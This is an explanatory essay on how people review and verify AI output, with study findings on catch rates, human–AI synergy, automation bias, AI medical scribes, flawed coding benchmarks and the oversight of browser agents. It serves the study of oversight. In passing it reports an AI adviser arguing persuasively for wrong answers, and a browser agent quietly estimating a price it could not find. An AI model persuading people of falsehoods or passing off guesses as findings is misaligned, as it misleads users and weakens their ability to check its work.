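# Reviewing versus verifying AI output, and whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

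## What do review, verification and a human–AI combination mean?

An AI system drafts a report for a client. The draft makes ten factual claims, such as the date of a merger and the number of people a factory employs, and a colleague has to approve it before it goes out. Many organisations that use AI have a step like this, and they count on a person to stop errors before anyone acts on the output. Whether that person does stop them depends a good deal on what "approve" means in practice.

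General review means that a person reads an AI output and decides whether it seems acceptable, with no fixed list of what to check or what to check it against. The colleague does this if they read the draft from top to bottom, find that it hangs together, and sign. Verification means testing identified claims or properties of an output against a criterion set beforehand, using evidence that does not come from the output itself. The colleague does this if they take the claim about the factory, open the company's annual report and compare the two figures. Reading the draft slowly three times is still general review, because the colleague has nothing to check it against except what they happen to remember, and a fluent, consistent draft can be false.

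A reviewer must also make some decisions that require judgement, which means choosing between options when no pre-set target settles the matter because the right choice depends on how one weighs different errors. Suppose the draft ends by recommending that the client buy the factory. No annual report can settle whether the client should, because the answer depends on whether the client would rather risk buying a bad factory or missing a good one.

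Standards bodies don't all use these words the same way. NIST, the US standards institute, defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a thing fulfils specified requirements. Its glossary takes this definition from ISO 9000:2015, the quality-management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization. ERA's *Review*, a glossary entry from the EU Agency for Railways, uses the same standard to define review as determining whether something is suitable, adequate or effective for its objectives. Both definitions fit the split above fairly well. But IEC's *review* (2013), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines review as a kind of verification, and ISO's *Quality management* (2026), the edition that replaced the 2015 text in May, modified definitions again. A contract that requires "review" or "verification"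 may therefore mean either operation, so it is safer to ask what the checker compares with what.

### Catch rate, false-rejection rate and overreliance

Suppose two of the ten claims are false, and three colleagues each check the draft. The first approves it without reading it, and so misses both false claims. The second flags one false claim and one sound one. The third is more suspicious, and flags both false claims and two sound ones. Each colleague judges eight of the ten claims correctly, so all three have an accuracy of 80%, even though their work is not equally good.

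Two rates show how the colleagues differ. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the checker identifies as wrong. It is 0% for the first colleague, 50% for the second and 100% for the third. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the checker rejects, which is 0%, 12.5% and 25% respectively. Overall accuracy combines the two, weighted by how common errors are, so it depends less on the catch rate as the AI improves. If the AI were right 99 times in 100, the colleague who never reads the output would score 99% while catching no errors.

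Neither number is enough alone, because a checker can catch every error by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates skill from caution. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) both apply it to the oversight of AI. *Beyond Accuracy* distinguishes an overseer's sensitivity (how well they tell a flawed recommendation from a sound one) from their criterion (how much evidence of a problem they want before they reject). On the standard version of the theory, a checker who catches 50% of errors and rejects 16% of correct answers has the same sensitivity as a more cautious one who catches 84% and rejects 50%. An instruction to "be more careful" could therefore raise the catch rate without making anyone better at spotting errors.

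The terms "hit" and "false alarm" can be confusing because papers define them differently. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a "hit" is an error that the overseer rejects. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" is correct AI advice that the person accepts, and a "false alarm" is wrong advice that they accept. A high false-alarm rate therefore means too much suspicion in the first paper and too little in the second.

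Overreliance is accepting AI output when it is wrong. For a checker who can only accept or reject, the rate of overreliance is the share of errors they miss, so someone who catches half the errors has over-relied on the other half. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives this as the common definition, together with delegating to a system when one should not. It treats overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust. For example, an office worker who thinks poorly of the AI but signs off on its wrong output because a client is waiting has still over-relied on it.

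The opposite fault, underreliance, is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept everything an accurate system suggests will perform well without distinguishing good advice from bad. A good result from a reviewed process is therefore weak evidence that the review helped.

### The three measurements

A human–AI combination is any arrangement in which a person and an AI system both contribute to one result. To evaluate a combination, researchers need to measure how well the human does alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well they do together on the same task. To measure the human alone, some studies ask people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion, and others use a separate control group that never sees it.

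A human–AI combination can succeed in two ways. Human augmentation means that the combination performs better than the human alone. Human–AI synergy means that it performs better than both the human alone and the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) write synergy as HAI > max(H, AI), where HAI, H and AI are the performance of the combination, the human alone and the AI alone. Many papers call synergy complementarity.

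For example, an AI might get 90 of 100 questions right, while a person working alone gets 80. The person then reviews the AI's answers and may change any of them. Each change can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one.

| What the reviewer does | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Final score | Against the person alone (80) | Against the AI alone (90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes answers, mostly well | 4 | 2 | 92 | +12 | +2 |
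| Changes answers, mostly badly | 1 | 3 | 88 | +8 | −2 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90 | +10 | 0 |

The reviewer who repairs four answers and spoils two reaches 92, which is both augmentation and synergy. The one who repairs one and spoils three reaches 88, which is augmentation without synergy. That second reviewer could truthfully report that working with AI had raised their score by eight points, but the organisation would have done better to use the AI's answers unchanged. In the last row, a person who contributes nothing still shows an augmentation of ten points, two more than the second reviewer.

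Repairing an error also requires more than catching it, because the reviewer has to supply the right answer. On a question with many possible answers, a reviewer can catch an error and still fail to repair it. Reviewers can also lower overall accuracy by spoiling just a few correct answers. The second reviewer spoiled only 3 of 90, a false-rejection rate of about 3%, but there were nine times as many correct answers to spoil as errors to repair.

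Real studies produce the same pattern. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examines seven clinical case studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. In one of them, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with the help of a simulated AI. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the AI 80%, and the two together 77%. This is slight augmentation but not synergy, because the combination did better than the radiologists alone but worse than the AI alone. The AI was wrong 306 times, and the final decision was right in 203 of those cases, a catch rate of 66%. But the AI was right 1,242 times, and the final decision was wrong in 249 of those cases, so the combination made 46 fewer correct decisions than the AI alone.

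The same counts show why it matters which cases a catch rate is a share of. *Beyond AI advice* counts only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. In those cases, the radiologists mostly kept their first diagnosis, whoever was right. They kept it in 202 of 223 cases (91%) when they had been right and the AI wrong, and in 238 of 284 cases (84%) when they had been wrong and the AI right. Taken alone, the 91% would make them look excellent at rejecting bad advice.

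Synergy did occur in another of the seven case studies, in which endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from video clips. They scored 77% alone and 80% with a real AI tool, which scored 73% by itself. In this case, the people were already better than the AI at the task.

### What the comparison leaves out

Without the AI's own score, a study can report augmentation and can say nothing about synergy. This gap is very common. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many experiments, admitted only experiments with all three measurements. Its successor, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, uses AI agents to find and code new experiments on generative AI, and requires only the human alone and the combination. Of the 1,955 results it collected, 171 came with a score for the AI alone, fewer than one in eleven. Those few may also come from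 experiments that differ from the rest in other ways. (Both meta-analyses find augmentation on average, and no synergy.)

To pool results from such different tasks, both meta-analyses use a common unit, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation and corrected for small samples. If people alone average 80 points, people with AI average 88, and the standard deviation in each group (roughly, how far scores typically fall from the average) is 16 points, then g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative g means that the combination did worse than what it was compared with. A drawback is that g also depends on how widely scores vary, so the same eight-point difference would give a g of about 1 if the standard deviation were 8 points.

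Synergy is a demanding but narrow standard. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that it is purely relative. A person who gets 30% right and an AI that gets 35% achieve synergy by reaching 40% together, but nobody should act on their answers. One can also compute synergy only after learning the correct answers, so it cannot help a reviewer decide whether to overrule the AI on a doubtful claim. Nor does it account for the resources used to achieve the gain. Two more right answers in a hundred may justify an afternoon of a specialist's time in a hospital, but in few other settings.

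Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as the measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the person prevents rare but very expensive errors. If the AI may not act alone, knowing that it would have scored higher alone is of limited use in deciding how to staff the work.

### Why review and synergy belong together

Assistance and routing are two ways to combine a person and an AI. Assistance means showing a person AI-produced material before the person decides. Routing, which some papers call hybridisation, means collecting or assigning human and AI answers separately and choosing, case by case, which one to use. Review is a form of assistance in which the material is a finished answer and the person decides whether to let it stand. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Almost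 all the experimental evidence on human–AI combinations is therefore about people in roughly the reviewer's position, though researchers chose which arrangements to study, and these may not match what happens in workplaces.

So for a strong AI, asking whether review works is close to asking whether the combination achieves synergy. Without the colleague's review, the draft with its ten claims would have gone to the client as the AI wrote it, so the review is worth whatever it adds to that draft. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly counts human oversight of automated decision-making as effective when it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025), including by preventing harm, promoting fairness and raising quality.

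When the person is stronger than the AI, the combination has to outperform the person working alone to beat the better of the two. Suppose the AI gets 70 questions right out of 100, review brings that up to 76, and the same person working from scratch would have got 80. The reviewed answers include six more correct ones than the AI produced, but four fewer than the person would have produced alone.

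## What makes verification a different operation from general review?

A reviewer adds value to an AI's draft only by finding faults in it, and the faults they can find depend on what they compare the draft with. A verification procedure specifies that comparison in advance.

### The parts of a verification procedure

A complete procedure has six parts:

1. A unit to check. The checker splits the output into pieces that can be right or wrong on their own. "The plant employs 1,240 people" is such a piece. A whole page isn't, because half of it may be true.
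2. A criterion fixed beforehand. The checker decides what would count as correct before looking at the evidence, for example that the number must equal the year-end headcount for that site. Someone who decides afterwards can stretch the criterion, and 1,240 becomes "about right" once the records show 1,100.
3. Evidence independent of the output. This might be a staff register, the page that the draft cites, or a fresh calculation.
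4. A step that can return "fail". If every possible finding leads to approval, nobody has tested anything.
5. A recorded result. The checker writes down the claim, the evidence and the outcome, including "could not determine".
6. A stopping rule. The checker settles in advance how much to check, such as every number and every citation, or twenty claims drawn at random. Otherwise they stop when time runs out, and nobody knows how much of the draft the signature covers.

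Several of the relevant definitions come from quality management. BIS's *IS/ISO 9000* (2015), the Indian edition of the ISO vocabulary, describes audit criteria as the reference against which an auditor compares evidence. It also defines a record as a document that states results or provides evidence of activities, and notes that an inspection can show either conformity or nonconformity. ERA's *Objective evidence* repeats the vocabulary's definition of objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something. A checker may get these data by observation, measurement, test or other means.

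Verifying an AI draft requires evidence from outside the draft, which is a stricter condition than having supporting data. An AI can support a claim with a quotation from an annual report, but it may have made the quotation up. The quotation becomes evidence when the checker finds it in the original report.

General review has one of the six parts, because the reader can refuse to sign. It may also leave a record, though a signature shows only that somebody approved the draft, not what they compared it with. General review has no defined units, no criterion and no independent evidence, and the reader stops at the last line.

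### One paragraph, read and then verified

Suppose the AI's draft about the factory contains this paragraph:

> The plant employs 1,240 people. According to page 31 of the company's 2025 annual report, output per worker rose by 9% last year. The rise was due to the four-day week that the plant introduced in March.

A colleague doing general review reads the three sentences. A headcount of 1,240 is believable for a factory. The second sentence looks like a careful citation, with a page number. The explanation in the third makes sense, since rested people may well work faster. The sentences don't contradict each other, so the colleague approves the paragraph.

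That reading could have caught some errors. If the draft had given a headcount of 860 two pages earlier, or cited an annual report for a year that hasn't ended, an attentive reader would have had a good chance of noticing. A reader who knows the industry might also have asked why the paragraph leaves out last autumn's strike. But readers can't tell a wrong number of about the right size from a correct one just by reading it.

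To verify the paragraph, the colleague first lists its claims. The citation contains two claims, because page 31 could give the figure of 9% for something other than this plant. The colleague then writes down a criterion for each claim and downloads the report from the company's site instead of relying on the AI's summary.

| Claim | Criterion | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant employs 1,240 people | Equals the year-end headcount for this site | Table of sites in the annual report | Fail: the plant employs 860, and 1,240 is the company's total |
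| Page 31 reports a 9% rise in output per worker | The page contains that figure for 2025 | Page 31 | Pass |
| The 9% refers to this plant | The page gives the figure for this site alone | Page 31 | Fail: it covers all the company's sites |
| The four-day week caused the rise | Output rose after March, and by more than at a similar plant that kept five days | Monthly output at both plants | Undetermined: the company publishes only yearly figures |

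The causal claim is the hardest to deal with. Monthly figures could have refuted it fairly easily, for instance by showing that output stopped rising in February, but proving it would have been harder because the plant might have installed new machines in the same month as it changed its hours. As things stand, the colleague can't even say that output at this plant rose, since the 9% is for the whole company. "Undetermined" should not count as a pass, so the AI's user has to cut the sentence or find better evidence for it.

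Verification can miss problems too. If the annual report is wrong about the headcount, the colleague will confirm an error. The colleague will also miss the omitted strike, because no claim on the list mentions it. Catching it would require a separate criterion for completeness, such as "the draft must report every stoppage longer than a week". Forecasts can't be verified either. ISS's *verification*, a glossary entry from Serbia's standards institute, applies the term to claims about events that have already occurred or results that somebody has already obtained. If the draft had predicted another 5% rise next year, the colleague could have checked only the assumptions behind the prediction.

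### Inspection in software engineering

Software engineers faced a similar problem long before AI wrote drafts, because a program or specification can also read well and be wrong. Michael Fagan introduced formal inspections at IBM in the mid-1970s to find errors before they spread to later stages of development, where they cost much more to correct. *Software reviews*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, ranks inspections as the most rigorous type of review. Trained inspectors each read the product and note every defect they find, then meet under a moderator.

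An inspection therefore has a procedure, prepared readers and a written list of defects, all of which a colleague skimming an AI draft lacks. It may still not be verification, because a defect here is anything that would keep an inspector from approving the product, and in a requirements document that can simply be text the inspector disagrees with. Inspectors are verifying the text if they compare it with a specification or a contract, but if they compare it only with their own opinion, they are doing general review, even though they are following a procedure.

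IEEE (2008), the software standard numbered 1028, covers five procedures: management reviews, technical reviews, inspections, walk-throughs and audits. They are far apart in rigour. In a walk-through, the author leads colleagues through the work while they ask questions and comment on possible errors. In an audit, people from outside the project compare the work with specifications, standards or a contract, which is much closer to verification. An earlier edition, IEEE's *Standard for Software Reviews* (1997), calls a review systematic only if a team takes part, follows documented procedures and documents the results. One person who reads an AI draft and signs it is doing a nonsystematic review by that definition. (The standard doesn't forbid or discourage these.)

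A checklist partly turns review into verification, since it specifies in advance the units to check and sometimes the criteria. But a reader can tick "figures correct" after looking only at the draft, so a checklist leads to verification only if its items direct the reader to a source.

### Verification and judgement

Some questions about an AI output can't be answered from any source. *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, Frederickson's abstract for a November 2026 health-economics conference, separates these from the rest. Evidence synthesis means collecting published studies on a question and combining their results, and AI now helps with much of the sorting and copying. A person who confirms that the AI copied a number correctly from a study, or that the study meets an eligibility rule, is verifying, because both tasks have a target that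 somebody specified beforehand.

Borderline studies are different because including one risks letting in irrelevant evidence, excluding it risks losing relevant evidence, and which risk is worse depends on the review's purpose. Frederickson also gives the example of outcomes that studies measure in different ways. Combining all of them makes the synthesis more complete, while combining only those that match closely makes the results easier to compare. A second reviewer doesn't resolve such questions unless somebody states the decision rule and the tradeoff. Two reviewers may disagree without either being mistaken, or agree because they share an unstated preference.

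The abstract is a conceptual analysis with no measurements, so it doesn't show how often people confuse the two functions. The distinction is still useful in practice, because people can make some judgements once, in advance. For example, an editor has to judge how much evidence a client report needs before it can say that something "was due to" a particular cause. Once the editor has ruled that such claims need a comparison with a similar plant, anyone can verify whether a given claim has one. These checks still depend on the editor's judgement, so if the rule is poor, the checks will be poor too.

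### How much proof should a checker demand?

Even with a source to hand, a checker has to decide how sure to be before calling something an error. A recent study of AI medical scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, shows how much this decision matters. The vendors' usual reassurance is that a clinician signs every note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes.

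An AI model, Claude Opus 5, proposed 13,678 candidate errors in the notes, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. A panel of two AI models then compared each candidate with the full note and the full transcript. Their instructions were to reject a candidate if rejecting it was at all defensible, and a third model broke ties. The panel confirmed 618 errors, and 177 of the 565 notes (31%) contained at least one.

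A person reading only the note would have had little chance of catching many of these errors. Two of the products added physical examinations to notes of telephone calls. One note gave a paracetamol dose of 500 mg up to four times a day when the clinician had prescribed up to two 500 mg tablets each time. The lower dose doesn't look odd. The clinician who signs the note was at the consultation and may remember what they said, but Fox and colleagues did not measure how many errors signing clinicians catch.

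The researchers then took a fifth of the notes, which contained 1,295 candidates, and had the same model check them again with the same transcripts and settings but a more lenient instruction. The model confirmed 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Under the strict instruction, one product's share of confirmed candidates was also four and a half times another's. Under the lenient one, that ratio fell to 1.2, and two of the products swapped places in the ranking.

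The difference can be this large because confirming an error often involves more than comparing two texts. A reviewer can check a prescribed dose against the transcript, but must use judgment to decide whether an omission matters, whether an inference was reasonable or whether clinicians conventionally leave a detail out. Under the strict instruction, the panel could reject candidates on any of these grounds. In one group of 44 errors, the scribe had turned a phrase such as "yesterday" into a calendar date. The mismatch with the patient's words is easy to confirm, but its importance is harder to establish. The panel rated 2 of the 44 as highly important, while grading against a written clinical rubric classed 12 as critical.

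Two clinicians checked samples of the panel's work without knowing what it had decided. A physician who co-wrote the paper upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be genuine errors, so the strict panel had rejected real errors, including some it had rated important. These verdicts need some caution because one clinician accepted 29 of 30 items and the other accepted all 16. Fox and colleagues point out that this could mean either that nearly all the flags were right or that clinicians tend to accept flags.

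Choosing between the two instructions is therefore a judgement of the kind Frederickson describes. A strict standard suits a hospital that wants to accuse a supplier of specific errors and be sure of each one. If the hospital instead wants to find every note that might contain a dangerous dose, and has staff to sort out the false alarms, a lenient standard is better. We would learn very little from comparing the "error rates" of two hospitals that used different standards.

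### Is verification only careful review?

One might object that verification is just conscientious review, since a good reviewer looks things up. The official definitions partly support this. According to a note in Electropedia's *verification* (2024), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, the evidence for a verification can come from alternative calculations or from "reviewing documents".

The objection is right about conscientious reviewers. Someone who stops at the headcount and checks it against the annual report has verified it, even if their job is called reviewing. But they needed the annual report to learn that the headcount was 860 rather than 1,240, and another hour with the draft would not have shown them that.

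Expert knowledge is harder to classify. A colleague who used to work at the plant may know that it employs 860 people and catch the error without looking anything up. Their memory is evidence from outside the draft, so this comes close to verification. However, nobody else can inspect that memory, and the colleague may not know which of the other claims it covers. In practice, many reviewers recognise two or three claims, look up another and read past the rest. This mixes verification with general review, and without a record of which claims were checked, the organisation will probably treat all ten as checked.

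Rochia (2026), in *Don't Trust. Verify*, thinks that comparing an output with sources is not enough. He defines verification as examining the process behind an output: the inputs, the assumptions, the alternatives the system considered, and the limits on what it could produce. He imagines an organisation that approves an AI's summary of a regulation, acts on it, and weeks later has to justify the interpretation. The earlier approval is little help if nobody can reconstruct the reasoning.

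This is a fair point about interpretations, but it works less well as a definition of verification. Rochia himself says that most AI outputs don't expose the process that produced them, so his definition would make it impossible to verify many of the outputs that organisations most need to check. Yet anyone can compare a headcount with a register without knowing how the AI arrived at it, and a sound process can still produce a wrong number. To check the summary of the regulation, an employee could work from the legal text and write down their own reasons for reading it the same way. The organisation could then defend its decision without access to the AI's reasoning.

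### Faults that no checklist foresaw

A stronger objection is that a checklist covers only what its author thought of. No list of claims taken from the draft would have caught the strike in the factory example, which a reader noticed only by asking an open question ("what's missing here?"). If organisations replaced reading with checklists, they might catch more wrong numbers but miss more of the problems nobody thought to check for.

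The scribe study contains some evidence for this. Eleven of its twelve searches looked for a specific kind of error, and the twelfth was an open search for anything the researchers had not anticipated. Of the 618 confirmed errors, 41 (6.6%) came from the open search and matched none of the study's categories. That share may be too high, because the matching relied on the wording of each description and could have missed errors that belonged to a known category. The study also found a type of failure that did not fit the published classifications. A clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately switched to a wrist brace, but two of the products recorded the thumb splint as applied. All the examples came from a single consultation, so nobody knows how common this is.

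So open-ended reading is worth keeping, but in the study it was used only to find possible errors, and the panel compared each one with the transcript before counting it. A human reviewer can do the same by reading the draft once without a list, writing down each suspicion as a claim, and then checking it against a source. If the suspicion proves correct, the next list can include it. The study doesn't show how well people do the open-ended reading, because AI models did all the searching. Neither method can show that a draft contains no further errors, because an error is checked only if it is first proposed.

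### When the criterion is wrong

A procedure can have all six parts and still give wrong results if the criterion doesn't match what the checker wants to know. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of AI programming, is a good example because it looks like verification at its best. Each of its 500 tasks gives an AI a reported problem from an open-source Python project. A computer then runs a fixed set of tests on the AI's code, which must pass them all. OpenAI built the set in 2024 from 1,699 problems, and had three experts independently review each problem to remove the faulty ones.

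OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%). Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the full set, and OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks outside the sample.

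In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of code, and the tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. Any solution that used a different name failed, however well it worked. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered things the description didn't mention. The tests for one mathematics library checked the fixes for three bugs, but the AI had been told about only one. Tests like these have a high false-rejection rate, and a reader of the scores would have blamed the AI for the failures.

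The audit could reveal little about the opposite fault, where tests let bad code through. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model kept failing them, so tests with that fault would rarely have made it into the sample. OpenAI found the fault when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken, some because the tests cover so little that incomplete fixes pass. The company withdrew its recommendation. Similarly, in the factory example, the false figure of 1,240 would have passed if the colleague had chosen the company's total headcount as the criterion for the plant.

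A test can also be much stronger evidence for one claim than for another. One SWE-bench task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly mention, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved it anyway. The model's reasoning contained details from the software's release notes, so it had apparently seen them in training. Passing the tests is some evidence that the model's code works, but much weaker evidence that the model can solve problems it has not seen before, which is what people were using the benchmark to measure.

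## Why do people miss errors when they review AI output?

The false headcount in the factory draft can reach the client because the colleague never opens the annual report, or because they open it and approve the sentence anyway. Psychological biases could explain why someone approves a claim with the evidence against it on their screen. If they never opened the report, another possible explanation is that checking takes time and usually finds no error.

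### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Research on it began in aviation, where the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied people flying simulated aircraft with automated aids in the 1990s. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), the later literature separates two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. Approving the figure of 1,240 is an error of commission. The colleague would make an error of omission if they asked an AI to list the risks at the plant, got a list that left out the strike, and looked no further.

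In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed such lapses to how people allocate attention. If they are right, expertise should protect people only partly, because experts have limited attention too.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues fits this prediction. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3%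 to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These numbers don't measure how often radiologists miss the errors of real products, because the suggestions were simulated and clinics would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of automation bias in physicians. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians took part, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had planted. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the AI, and those with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

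Because both groups had access to advice, the gap between them combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. Other studies suggest that bad advice does reduce accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below its baseline. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

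### Seeing the answer first

Anchoring means someone who has already seen an answer stays close to it, even if they try to work the problem out themselves. Unlike automation bias, it doesn't depend on trust in machines, so a colleague's guess could have the same effect. The mammogram experiment can't separate the two, because the radiologists saw each suggestion and believed it came from an AI. To tell them apart, researchers could give some radiologists the same wrong ratings and say they came from a colleague.

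People who answer before they see the AI's answer can still be misled by it, so anchoring can't fully explain their errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians recorded an answer, saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, and could then change their own. The researchers planted no errors, so all the wrong advice was the AI's own. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these cases (65%) and abandoned it in the other 17.

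### Fluent text and supporting sources

Readers may also take fluent text as a sign that its content is true. This is reasonable with human authors, who often know a subject well if they write clearly about it, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats it as plausible that fluency misleads readers, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

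The nearest evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave students 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then had an AI adviser discuss five of them with each student, arguing for answers the researchers had chosen. In one experiment, with 420 students, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer on the last question, which the students had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. A conversation of up to five minutes persuaded 42% of students to switch. Other students saw only a one-line message naming the "correct" answer, and 17% of them switched, compared with about 3% expected by chance.

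The one-line message contained no reasoning, so the 17% roughly indicates how much effect seeing an AI's answer can have by itself. The rest of the effect came from the conversation, but that included arguments and replies to objections as well as polished wording. A cleaner test of fluency would present the same argument in polished and clumsy prose.

Jones and colleagues also tested human advisers who, like the AI, were told which answer to defend. The human advisers won people over 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The AI did so 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. Its smaller drop might mean that people give themselves away when they defend a false answer, and that the AI's false arguments are harder to spot. However, the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

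Citations can make a wrong answer look well supported. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and no source seemed to support it, physicians whose initial answer was right kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When at least one source seemed supportive, they kept it in 8 of 23 (35%). The numbers are small, and the study did not randomly assign supportive citations, so physicians who were already partly persuaded may have rated the sources generously. Still, because the AI chose which sources to show, opening them is a better check on whether it reported them correctly than on whether its answer is right.

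### Assistants that are consistently wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to distrust an AI that keeps making mistakes. The AI adviser argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. The researchers also varied whether students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the share of students who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

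| Experiment | Correct answers revealed? | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students unsure of their fifth answer | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Students unsure of their fifth answer | No | 90% | 89% |
| Students sure of their fifth answer, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Students sure of their fifth answer, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers relied much less on the adviser with the bad record. Students without this feedback relied on both advisers about equally (the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant). In the first four conversations of the experiment with 420 students, which covered questions they felt sure about, the adviser persuaded students without feedback 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Resisting many of the false claims didn't make these students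 more suspicious of the adviser on the final question.

The adviser in these experiments was trying to persuade, which an AI drafting a client report normally isn't. The students were also told not to look anything up, so they could do only general review. A reviewer who compares a claim with a source gets the feedback these students lacked, because each comparison also shows how reliable the AI is. Without such comparisons, the feedback may come months later, when a client discovers the wrong headcount, or never.

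### Rare errors

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it seldom appears. Wolfe and colleagues described this in 2005, and psychologists call it the low-prevalence effect. It suggests that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as AI improves and errors become rarer. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice in medical consultations, similarly warns in its introduction that high accuracy can raise the risk that doctors accept the remaining errors without noticing them.

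Jones and colleagues' results show that a good record can quickly make people less careful. Students dealt with an adviser that had been right four times. Among those who were sure of a correct answer, 38% gave it up for a wrong one if they had received no feedback on the adviser, compared with 67% if feedback had confirmed that it was right each time. But four conversations is a much shorter record than months of reviewing an AI's drafts.

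Catch rates are hard to measure at realistic error rates. If one draft in a hundred is wrong, researchers need about 5,000 reviews to observe 50 errors, so they tend to use material with a much higher error rate, such as 30% in the mammogram experiment. The catch rates they report are therefore probably higher than reviewers would achieve at work.

### Checks with no clear end

Even an attentive reviewer has to decide when they have checked enough. This is especially difficult with AI agents that use a web browser, because the reviewer has to examine both the answer and the trace, a record of the agent's steps that usually consists of text and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies on checking such an agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

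The first group of employees ran the agent themselves. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent had left the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

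Next, the researchers showed people finished answers with one of three summaries of the trace. People caught 39% of wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan, visit the right website and still misread the price, and a flowchart of the plan won't show that mistake.

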